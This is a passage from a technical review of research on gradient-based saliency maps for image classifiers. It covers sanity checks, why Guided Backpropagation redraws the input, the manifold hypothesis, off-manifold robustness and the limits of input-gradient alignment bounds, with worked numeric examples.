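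The evidence for the density hypothesis is mixed. One of the two terms in score matching penalises the gradient's length, and that penalty alone produced more recognisable pictures. The improvement may therefore have little to do with density modelling, although anti-score-matching, which acts only on the trace, made everything worse. Results also depended heavily on the settings. Among score-matched networks with at least 69% accuracy, the share of recognised pictures ranged from 41% to 86%, and the network that reached 86% had an accuracy of 75.4%.

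The standard network's implicit density was also higher for noisy images than for real ones. Such a density models photographs poorly, so it can only partly explain the structure in ordinary gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should produce any fit at all. They conjecture that adversarial training has effects similar to score matching, which would explain the clear pictures in robust networks' gradients.

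### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

The gradient of a shifted logit is still a true derivative of something the network computes, but several popular methods alter the gradient during the backward pass. In the best known, Guided Backpropagation, the gradient passes back only through ReLU units that were active for the image, as an ordinary gradient does, but the method also sets every negative gradient value to zero at each ReLU. Its maps show crisp outlines where the plain gradient shows noise.

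Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also tried randomizing a single layer while the others kept their trained weights. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. A method that gives the same map despite these changes cannot help explain what the network learned.

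Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly in these tests. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, and Adebayo and colleagues at first reported that no amount of randomization affected it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced part of that result to a programming error. In a correction, Adebayo and colleagues state that randomizing the lower layers distorts the Guided Backpropagation map, but randomizing the higher layers does not. Even with all weights random, the map looks much like the input.

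For Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, randomizing the top layers alone reduced the rank correlation with the original map to about zero. But the correlation between absolute scores stayed high, and the bird in the photograph remained visible. Multiplying by the input causes this. For example, if four pixels have the values (0, 0, 0.9, 1), the gradient (2, −1, 1, −2) gives the scores (0, 0, 0.9, −2), and the unrelated gradient (−1, 3, −2, 1) gives (0, 0, −1.8, 1). The signs are reversed, but a map of absolute values highlights the same two pixels.

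Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output can also look like a sensible explanation, because objects have edges and people expect a classifier to rely on objects.

### Why modified backpropagation redraws the input

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image in a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and enough filters. The plain gradient of the same network is random noise.

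As a two-dimensional example, suppose the input points in the direction (1, 0) and the active units have weight vectors (0.5, −0.87), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). Each unit feeds the output with a weight of +1 or −1, chosen at random. The plain gradient is the sum of the three vectors with these signs, which averages (0, 0) over all choices of sign. Guided Backpropagation leaves out the vectors with a minus sign, so its average is (1, 0), the direction of the input. A unit is active only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with the input, so adding the vectors without cancellation tends to recover the input's direction.

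Convolutional networks make this easy because each filter covers only a small patch. In a random network where every unit was connected to every pixel, Nie and colleagues found that 4,096 hidden units were too few and the map was noise.

In a trained VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map whichever class the researchers chose. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. It would score very well on a simple stability test, even though it did not reflect the complete change in the network's decision.

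Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in methods that pass back only positive contributions, among them some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices turns almost any starting vector in the same direction. For example, let every layer replace (u, v) with ((2u + v)/3, (u + 2v)/3):

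| Layers passed | Starting from class A | Starting from class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

The two vectors start at right angles, but after three layers their cosine similarity is 0.997. The map for "cat" is then nearly identical to the map for "dog". Most of the modified methods behaved this way on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The main exception was DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix.

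Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain these cases with one theory. They show that Guided Backpropagation and the methods based on positive contributions all filter the backward signal to increase its inner product with the layer's activations. Their first theorem covers a random network with one hidden layer. If the weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction and there are enough of them, any such method produces a map that is approximately the input.

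A second theorem extends the argument to deeper networks. It assumes that a layer's weight vectors are equally long and at right angles. If the signal from above points along the layer's activations, the map produced below is at least as close to the input as it would be if the signal consisted of independent random values. Alignment at one layer therefore helps alignment at the next. This still happens when the upper weights are randomized, which is why the maps persist.

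In VGG16, Zheng and colleagues switched the layers from the plain rule to a filtering rule one at a time, starting at the top. The cosine similarity between map and input rose as more layers used the filter. The similarity was higher with random weights than with trained ones, whose vectors are less evenly spread and less close to right angles. For these methods, then, a close resemblance between map and image reflects how the method works, and training reduces that resemblance.

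Zheng and colleagues nevertheless defend the maps. They argue that a map shows which information from the input the network has kept, rather than scoring its importance. A trained network's map loses the leaves and branches around a bird because they do not activate the network's higher layers. Some changes to the upper layers also affect the maps. When the researchers set most of those layers' weights to zero instead of randomizing them, much of the picture disappeared. Guided Backpropagation may therefore help in studying what a network filters out, but it does not explain why the network chose one class over another.

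### Replies to the two objections

Defenders of plain gradients can point out that this method passed the randomization tests. The theorems about robustness and alignment also concern plain gradients, so Guided Backpropagation's failure on those tests does not count against the theorems.

However, the test is easy to pass. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score under a common similarity measure, since two noise maps have nothing in common. Plain gradients in deep networks pass partly because they are noisy. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation found patches that mattered more to the prediction than plain gradients did. They conclude that the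 test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

Failing a sanity check is not conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that the digit is the only thing in an MNIST picture, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network might both highlight it for good reason. They built tasks where the right answer depends on one of two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon, so they knew which object the network needed. After training, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for untrained networks covered both objects.

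Researchers still use the test with these limits in mind. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary check while citing the criticism. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and compares maps by absolute correlation, so a map with all its signs reversed counts as unchanged.

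The randomization tests also do not answer the argument from softmax. They show that a gradient depends on the weights, but the weights determine the shared part of the logits as well as the differences between them. The direct reply to that argument is to stop explaining single logits. Lerma and Lucas recommend the gradient of the probability, which is a weighted sum of score-difference gradients:

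∇pᵢ = pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ (∇Sᵢ − ∇Sⱼ)

Any function added to all the logits cancels in each bracket. In the worked example, all three versions of the classifier give a gradient in the direction (3, 4). Its length is only about 0.0002 because the classifier is very confident, and rounding errors or small irregularities left by training can outweigh a gradient that short. The gradient of the score difference has the same direction and a length of 5. With many classes, it requires choosing a rival class. It then explains why the network preferred "gazelle" to "impala", for example, and a different rival may give a different map.

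Tests that remove pixels need the same care. Setting a to 0 in the example lowers the first logit by 6 in the original classifier and by 2 in the version with −2a − 6b added, but it lowers the probability from 0.99995 to 0.982 in both. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy.

The gradient of a score difference can still change greatly when the difference itself barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its gradient by as much as mε for each input feature. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, adding the same ripple to the score difference of 10 changes it by at most 0.001 and hardly moves the boundary, but can change one entry of the gradient by 10. Limits on curvature rule out such ripples, but only a comparison between classes removes a smooth function added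 to every logit.

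## The view that gradients are meaningful when they lie along the data

Part of a gradient may have little to do with the decision. To identify the meaningful part, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose comparing the gradient with the data as a whole instead of the single input. They consider a gradient meaningful if changing the image along it would produce another realistic image. Input alignment gives no credit to a gradient that marks where extra strokes would turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, even though the result would be realistic.

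### Data on a line in the plane

Researchers widely assume that real images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. The tangent space at an image is the set of directions in which the image can change slightly and stay close to this surface. For an image of a digit, moving in one such direction might make the strokes a little thicker. Random noise almost always points nearly at right angles to the tangent space.

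Suppose every input in a dataset has the form (t, 1), so the data lie on a horizontal line at height 1. The tangent space is then the horizontal direction. Projecting the gradient (3, 4) onto it leaves the on-manifold part, (3, 0), and removes the off-manifold part, (0, 4).

This comparison can give the opposite result from input alignment. At the input (0, 1), the gradient (3, 0) is at right angles to the input but lies entirely along the data. The gradient (0, 4) points exactly along the input, but in a direction in which the data never varies.

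The off-manifold part of a gradient does not affect how a classifier treats real data. The three classifiers below have the same score at every point on the line, because x₂ is always 1 there:

| Score | Gradient | Fraction of the gradient's length along the line | Distance from (2, 1) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 4 | (3, 0) | 1 | 3.33 |
| 3x₁ + 4x₂ | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 2 |
| 3x₁ + 4 + 50(x₂ − 1) | (3, 50) | 0.06 | 0.20 |

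The off-manifold part of a gradient may therefore be an accident of training, or someone may have added it to mislead. In a 2023 workshop version of their paper, Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work that manipulated explanations by changing a model only outside the image manifold. Projecting the explanations onto the manifold defended against this manipulation.

Bordt and colleagues hold that attributions unrelated to the data are not explanations, "even if they were highly salient to the model". This is debatable, because the third classifier changes its answer when x₂ falls by about 0.2, and a map that leaves out x₂ hides the weakness an attacker would use. Projection is suitable for studying how predictions vary among real images, but not how the network reacts to any input it might receive.

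### How much of a gradient lies along the data

Bordt and colleagues measure the fraction of an attribution vector E that lies in the tangent space:

length of the projection of E / length of E

A random vector scores about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is the number of pixel values.

Nobody knows the manifold of real photographs, so the researchers made datasets with known manifolds. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST, with an encoder that compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers back into an image. They used the decoder to generate new digits, each from 10 random numbers. The decoder's derivatives give the exact tangent space at each generated digit. For harder datasets such as CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, this method did not produce good enough images, so the researchers used reconstructions of real images and estimated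 the tangent spaces.

| Attribution on the generated digits | Average fraction in the tangent space |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient, standard training | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, standard training | 0.40 |
| Plain gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 |

Adversarial training also raised the fraction on the three other datasets where the researchers tried it. During standard training on the digits, the fraction started at chance level, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, but this fall did not occur with adversarial training.

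The researchers also asked people to compare maps without telling them what the maps were. In 600 comparisons, people chose the tangent part of an attribution as more structured 580 times and never chose the off-manifold part. The tangent part has structure even for a random vector, so this result is weaker evidence than the count suggests. A better test compared two whole attributions of the same digit, and people chose the one with the larger tangent fraction 315 times and the other 143 times.

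On CIFAR-10, people preferred gradient times input to the plain gradient by 217 to 36 when asked which better highlighted the object. However, multiplying by the image puts some of that image into the map, which could explain the preference without appealing to manifolds.

A large fraction is at best a necessary condition for a good explanation. A random vector from the tangent space has a fraction of 1 but contains no information about the network, so it fails the randomization tests. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge this and say an attribution must relate to both the model and the data.

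They also prove that high accuracy does not guarantee alignment. For example, data could lie along a staircase, with the class depending only on whether a point is left or right of a vertical line. That line is the straight boundary with the widest margin, and a classifier based on it has a horizontal gradient everywhere. The gradient therefore runs along the data on the treads but at right angles to the data on the risers. For any number of dimensions above one, they construct a similar case in which the classifier makes no errors, but more than 49% of its gradients lie in the tangent space and more than 49% are at right angles to it. This boundary also has the widest margin, so even preferring robust boundaries does not ensure alignment at every point.

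### Robustness to changes that leave the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect this geometry to robustness. Let f be one of the model's outputs, and let u be random noise with variance σ² in every feature. The off-manifold part of the noise, u_off, is the part at right angles to the tangent space. A model has relative off-manifold robustness at level r if

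average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))² ≤ r

It has on-manifold gradient alignment at level r if

‖∇f(x) − ∇_on f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ r

where ∇_on f is the gradient's projection onto the tangent space. Lower values of r mean more robustness and more alignment.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent as the noise shrinks to zero. By a first-order Taylor expansion, a tiny noise vector changes the output by

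f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ⟨∇f(x), u⟩

For the gradient (3, 4) and noise (a, b), the change in f is 3a + 4b, and its square is 9a² + 24ab + 16b². The noise in the two features is independent, so the middle term averages to zero and the average square is 25σ². In general, it is σ²‖∇f‖². With only the off-manifold noise, the change is 4b and the average square is 16σ². Dividing this by 25σ² gives 0.64, which is also the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length.

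The theorem therefore describes the same property in two ways, and does not explain why training would produce it. It also concerns average noise, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. The classifier with the score 3x₁ has perfect off-manifold robustness, but moving the input (0.01, 1) by 0.01 along the line flips its label. For larger noise, the equivalence also depends on curvature, because a step at right angles to a strongly curved manifold may land on another part of the manifold.

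By this definition, r equals 1 minus the square of the fraction of the gradient's length in the tangent space, so the earlier fractions of 0.31 and 0.68 correspond to r values of about 0.90 and 0.54. Even in the adversarially trained network, which had the fraction of 0.68, roughly half of the gradient's squared length was off the manifold. But the other half lay in only 10 of 1,024 directions, a far larger share than those directions would hold by chance.

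### Signal, distractor and the best possible classifier

Some realistic changes to an image have nothing to do with its class, such as a change in the colour of the sofa behind a cat. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

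Formally, the signal is the set of pixels that a mask selects in each image. The mask must be the smallest one for which the pixels it hides have the same distribution in every class. The signal manifold is the surface on which the selected pixels lie.

A Bayes optimal classifier is the best that anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how the data arise. If all classes are equally common, it assigns class i the probability

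p(i | x) = p(x | i) / Σⱼ p(x | j)

The densities are undefined away from the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues blur the data slightly with noise. They then state that the input gradients of a Bayes optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold. The proof starts from

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

Each density gradient on the right is supposed to lie in the tangent space, so their combination lies there too. The distractor has the same distribution in every class, so it is supposed to add the same vector d to each density gradient. Because the probabilities sum to 1, its total contribution is d − d = 0.

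Both steps need stronger assumptions than the definitions provide. Suppose the class y is +1 or −1, and the lighting in a photograph is a random number n. The object's brightness is x₁ = y + n and the background's is x₂ = n. The background is statistically independent of the class, so by the definition it is the distractor. But the best classifier subtracts it, because x₁ − x₂ = y. The classifier's gradient is (1, −1), which gives the distractor as much weight as the signal.

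Statisticians call a feature like this background a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that optimal linear classifiers can give large weights to suppressors, and suggest that lighting and weather may be suppressors in photographs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains that a suppressor is unrelated to the class on its own but becomes informative once the other feature is known. The vector d then differs between classes and no longer cancels.

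The same example is a counterexample to the step about tangent spaces. The two classes lie on parallel lines, x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = −1, and the gradient (1, −1) is perpendicular to both. At a point on one line, the blurred density of the other class increases towards the other line, which is a direction off the manifold.

The proof works if all classes share one manifold, the blur is the same for each class, and the distractor is independent of the signal within each class. Cats and dogs pasted onto random backgrounds would meet the last condition, but animals and backgrounds photographed under the same lamp would not.

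### Why robust training might favour the manifold

The theorems do not involve adversarial training or any other practical method. To connect the theorems to practice, Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, and that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. The second hypothesis is surprising because robust training methods penalise sensitivity equally in every direction.

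Their main argument is that the training data break this symmetry. A penalty on the gradient's length splits into two parts:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇_on f‖² + λ‖∇_off f‖²

Reducing the on-manifold part of the gradient makes the classes harder to separate, but reducing the off-manifold part does not. For example, replacing the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ with 3x₁ + 4 lowers the squared length of the gradient from 25 to 9 and leaves every prediction on the data unchanged. Training should therefore remove the off-manifold part first. Any later gain in robustness should reduce accuracy, which an experiment can check.

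The argument assumes that a network can change one part of its gradient without affecting the other. Srinivas and colleagues also note that the argument may not be exact when the signal manifold differs from the data manifold, because the optimal gradient should then also avoid the distractor.

Linear models provide a further argument. If training penalises the size of the weights, the final weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs. When those inputs all lie in a flat subspace through the origin, so do the weights, and changing an input at right angles to the subspace does not affect the output. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend this to two-layer networks with data in such a subspace, where only the first layer is trained.

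Without a penalty, training never changes the off-manifold part of the weights, because no training input has an off-manifold part. The random starting values remain, and with high probability the off-manifold gradient has a length of at least

√( ½ × share of units active at x × share of directions off the subspace )

If half of the units are active and 90% of directions are off the subspace, this is about 0.47. A penalty on the weights multiplies the leftover values by a factor slightly below 1 at each step. A factor of 0.9999 shrinks them to less than 1% of their original size after 50,000 steps. In experiments, starting from smaller random weights also made networks more robust off the subspace, but hardly affected robustness to attacks within it.

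These results support the idea that off-manifold sensitivity is often left over from the start of training and that a penalty can remove it with little downside. They do not cover adversarial training or curved manifolds. The lighting example contradicts the argument by Srinivas and colleagues that a linear model gives no weight to features uncorrelated with the label.

### Perceptual alignment rises and then falls

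There is no rigorous proof for trained networks, so the case rests mainly on experiments. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods: a penalty on the gradient's length, a penalty on output changes under noise, training on noisy images, and adversarial training with perturbations limited in Euclidean length. They applied each method at many strengths, from almost no robustness to far too much. They used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image, and measured how much random perturbations of a fixed size changed the output along the manifold and off it.

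To judge perceptual alignment, they would ideally have compared each gradient with that of the Bayes optimal classifier, which nobody has for photographs. They used the score, the gradient of the data's log-density, as a substitute. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, provides an estimate:

score ≈ (denoised image − image) / σ²

They compared the gradient with this estimate using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the activations of AlexNet, an older image classifier. LPIPS agrees well with human judgments.

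The results followed the same pattern across the training methods, and the researchers divide it into three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Likeness of gradient to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along the manifold | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
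| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Drops steeply | Falling |

On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, likeness to the score also rose and then fell along with accuracy. On full-size ImageNet, the researchers used existing robust networks, and likeness rose with robustness across the whole range those networks covered.

The most important finding by Srinivas and colleagues is that gradients look less like the data once robustness passes a certain point, because the network has started to ignore differences between real images. Accuracy drops at the same point, as their main argument predicts. Etmann and colleagues had seen alignment rise with robustness or level off, which could suggest that more robustness never hurts. Srinivas and colleagues recommend that robustness benchmarks distinguish between changes along the manifold and changes off it, and that networks be no more robust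 than the Bayes optimal classifier.

The evidence for off-manifold robustness is weaker than the curves suggest. The on- and off-manifold perturbations were the same size, but only 128 of the 3,072 directions were tangent to the manifold. A network with a random gradient would be equally sensitive to small perturbations of either kind, even though only about 4% of the gradient's squared length would lie along the manifold. A network could therefore appear more robust off the manifold than along it even if 90% of its gradient's squared length was off-manifold.

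Using the score as a substitute also causes problems because the score describes the whole image, while the ideal gradient is supposed to ignore the distractor. A gradient that resembles the score may therefore include the background, so the resemblance does not show that the network has found the signal. The score also may not lie along the manifold. In an appendix to the 2022 study, Bordt and colleagues show that if density falls with distance from the manifold, the score at a point just off the manifold may mostly point back towards it, whatever the class.

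For the main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten logits and compared the sum with the score for images of any class. Srinivas and Fleuret's earlier objection to single logits also applies to this sum. Comparing the predicted class's gradient with the score for that class gave similar results, but that is the gradient of a single logit, so the objection applies there too.

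### A digit and the letter A

Srinivas and colleagues tested this directly with images that each contained an MNIST digit as the signal and, above or below it, the letter "A" as the distractor. The letter was the same in every image, so it gave no information about the digit. They added noise to only the digit or only the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit.

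This supports the hypothesis in a case where the right answer is known. However, the letter never varies with the digit's appearance, so using it as a suppressor would not improve the network's predictions. A harder test would vary the brightness of the digit and the letter together.

Many tasks have no distractor. In ordinary MNIST the background is blank and the whole digit matters. In a dataset with many varied classes, even the background can give clues, for example if some images show deep space. The signal is then the entire image, and Srinivas and colleagues accept that even a Bayes optimal classifier's gradient would not single out particular regions. They suggest that defining the signal by directions in input space instead of by pixels might help.

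### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites this account as a reason to use adversarially trained networks. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports separate measurements of loss gradients in attacks that try to reconstruct images like those in a classifier's private training set. The gradients often pointed away from the manifold and gave the attack little useful guidance.

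*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. The paper estimates the dimension of this set for 18 CIFAR-10 networks by adjusting random noise along the gradient until the network confidently assigns it to the class. For a standard network, the set had about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions. For the most robust networks it had about 250, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. The images produced from noise were recognisable only for a few classes in the most robust networks, where the dimension was lowest.

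This fits the idea that robust networks follow the data more closely, but it does not test off-manifold robustness. A network that ignored every off-manifold change would stay confident on images with any amount of off-manifold noise, so its confident set would have a very high dimension. The low dimensions suggest that robust networks do respond to off-manifold changes far from the data, where the theorems don't apply.

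A result from language models shows that discarding the off-manifold part of derivatives can make them less useful. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) examined a tool that uses average derivatives to read which words a model's internal state favours. They proved that, under certain conditions, changes to the network off the manifold of its usual internal states can alter this reading without affecting the model's output. They also trained a small add-on that erased chosen concepts from the reading while the output stayed the same. Keeping only the tangent part of the derivatives, an apparent remedy, made the tool substantially worse, because much of the tangent part cancelled out in the middle and later layers.

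## When a bound on likeness between input and attribution says nothing

The manifold account compares a gradient with the data as a whole, while the inequalities of Etmann and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues compare it with a single input. Both inequalities are true, but how much they rule out depends on the network, the image size and even the number used to represent black.

### Which way the inference runs

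Etmann and colleagues' tighter bound is an upper limit on linearized robustness:

ρ̃(x) ≤ α†(x) + |β†| / ‖g†‖

If the binarized alignment at some image is 0.1 and the offset term is 0.05, linearized robustness is at most 0.15. Low alignment with a small offset therefore implies low robustness, but high alignment alone implies nothing about robustness. For example, a classifier with weights (3, 4) and a bias of −9.9 has an alignment of 2 at the input (2, 1), and removing the bias would not change that alignment. But the classifier's score there is only 0.1, so its robustness is 0.02. The bound is 3.98, nearly 200 times the actual robustness.

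High alignment is evidence of robustness only when the offset is known to be small, because the two-sided inequality then applies. Summaries of the theorem often omit this condition. Singh and colleagues write that, for locally linear networks, the dot product of image and gradient is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. That version leaves out the offset and the division by the gradient's length. With weights (0.03, 0.04) and a bias of 0.05, the dot product at (2, 1) is 0.1, but the distance to the boundary is 3.

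Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, base a training method on the reverse inference, from alignment to robustness. Their penalty aligns the gradient of the loss with the image, and does the same for features inside the network. They prove that if the gradient is exactly parallel to the image, a small change perpendicular to the image does not alter the loss to first order. They set aside changes along the image, arguing that these mostly strengthen or weaken features already present.

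A linear classifier can meet the method's requirement and still not be robust. Suppose its weights are (−3, −4), its bias is 25.1, and the positive label is correct at the input (3, 4). The loss gradient there is exactly parallel to the input, as the method requires, but the score is only 0.1, and moving the input 0.02 further from the origin flips the label. Lin and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1, so moving one of their images this way slightly increases its contrast.

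Their condition also did not carry over to new images. In the first layer, the cosine similarity reached about 0.94 on training images but only 0.47 to 0.54 on test images. At a cosine of 0.5, the perpendicular component of the gradient still has 87% of the gradient's full length. The proposition therefore does not explain the trained networks' robustness, although the method may work. The networks resisted attacks well, beating adversarial training by up to 15.2% under one iterative gradient attack.

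### The number that stands for black

Alignment also depends on where the input encoding puts zero. At the input (2, 1), the classifier with weights (3, 4) and a bias of −5 has robustness 1 and alignment 2. Adding (2, −4) to every input and changing the bias to 5 leaves each input's score unchanged. The input becomes (4, −3), and the gradient is still (3, 4) and the robustness still 1, but the alignment falls to 0.

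| Added to every input | Input | Bias | Robustness | Alignment | Cosine | Offset term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 1) | −5 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 | 3 |
| (2, −4) | (4, −3) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | (1.4, 0.2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| (30, 40) | (32, 41) | −255 | 1 | 52 | 1.00 | 51 | 103 |

Adding a vector m to every input of a linear classifier changes the inner product of input and weights by ⟨m, w⟩, and subtracting the same amount from the bias keeps the score unchanged. A large enough shift along the weights therefore brings the cosine between input and weights arbitrarily close to 1 for any linear classifier, however fragile.

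This complicates the explanation by local linearity. Etmann and colleagues used the input term's share of the logit difference to judge how closely a network resembled a linear classifier without a bias. In the table, that share is 0% in the second row and 100% in the third, although the classifier is equally linear in both. The rise in the share that they measured on ImageNet could mean that the networks became less curved, but it could also mean that their linearized boundaries moved closer to the colour encoded as zeros.

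Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, used such shifts to test attribution methods. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network for values from −1 to 0 by adjusting only the first layer's biases, so that both networks gave the same output for the same digit. A method passes if it gives the same attribution map for both networks.

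| Method | Same map after a uniform shift? |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use the data's covariance | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients, black image as baseline | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients, zeros as baseline | No |
| Gradient times input | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | No |

SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to the input instead of a constant, Integrated Gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. They also designed a shift that made the gradient-times-input map of one digit look like a hand-drawn cat. Of the attribution methods, only PatternAttribution withstood both shifts.

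In fairness to Integrated Gradients, its attribution map stays the same if the baseline shifts along with the image, because the difference between them doesn't change. The failures occurred when the baselines stayed uniform while the images gained a pattern.

Alignment cannot be defended in the same way, because its definition contains no baseline to move. The inner product of input and gradient is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, so alignment changes under a shift just as those scores do. The plain gradient map passes the test and looks the same for both networks, but alignment, which is supposed to measure the map's likeness to the image, changes.

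Measuring likeness by correlation removes the effect of uniform shifts, because correlation ignores any constant added to all the pixels. Etmann and colleagues note that alignment equals the absolute Pearson correlation when the image and gradient both average zero and the image has length 1. However, subtracting an image's mean from its pixels removes part of the input term, so the theorem needs another error term to make up for it.

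In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoid comparing pixel values because they consider image and gradient to be different kinds of signal. They turn both into edge maps and measure how well the edges coincide. An edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels, so a constant added to every pixel cancels out, although an added checkerboard would not. No theorem yet connects their score to robustness, which they call an open challenge.

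### What a random direction achieves

Even in an agreed encoding, an alignment figure means little without a comparison. Let u be a direction chosen at random in a space of d input values. By symmetry, each entry of u has an average square of 1/d, and the products of different entries average zero. The average of ⟨x, u⟩² is therefore ‖x‖²/d, and its square root is

‖x‖ / √d

This is the root-mean-square pixel value, the square root of the average squared pixel value. A gradient unrelated to the image will typically reach an alignment of this size.

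A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. If the pixels range from 0 to 1 and have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, the image has a length of 194. The random-direction baseline for alignment is then 194/388 = 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.0026, and the median alignment with a random direction is about 0.34. A reported median alignment of 0.3 for such images would therefore be no higher than expected by chance.

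For images this large, the theorem requires little likeness between the gradient and the image, even in the most favourable case, where the offset term is zero. In that case, a linearized robustness of 0.3 requires an alignment of at least 0.3, which more than half of all random directions exceed. A robustness of 3 requires an alignment of at least 3, six times the baseline, so the gradient can't be random with respect to the image, but the cosine need only be 3/194, or about 0.015. To force a cosine of 0.5, robustness would have to be 97, meaning that the classifier withstands changes of 0.25 in a typical pixel. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why people see a picture in a robust network's gradient, even if its error term is zero.

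The bound for the predicted class's own gradient is even weaker. Its direction term is the length of the image multiplied by the distance between two normalized gradients. At a length of 194, an angle of one degree between those gradients makes the term 3.4, which is enough to make the bound vacuous for a network with a robustness of 3.

A random direction is also a weak baseline, because real gradients and real images share broad features for unrelated reasons. A gradient with the same value at every pixel appears as a blank map, but if the image's pixels average 0.45 and have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, its cosine with the image is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 and the alignment is 175. Subtracting 0.45 from every image pixel reduces both to zero.

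Etmann and colleagues found that signed inner products were more spread out in more robust ImageNet networks. Random directions would not produce this trend, so it needs an explanation. Robust networks may have smoother gradients. Photographs vary mostly in coarse patterns, so a smooth gradient tends to have larger inner products with any photograph. Pairing each gradient with a different image would test this. If alignment stayed as high, it would not be specific to each gradient's own input.

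Wang and colleagues ran a control of this kind for their edge-based score. They first ranked 38 vision systems by robustness with the score, using ten unlabelled photographs and no attacks. On average, the score put 84% of pairs of systems in the same order as an attack did, compared with about half for guessing. They then shuffled the locations of the gradient values, which destroyed the picture but kept the values.

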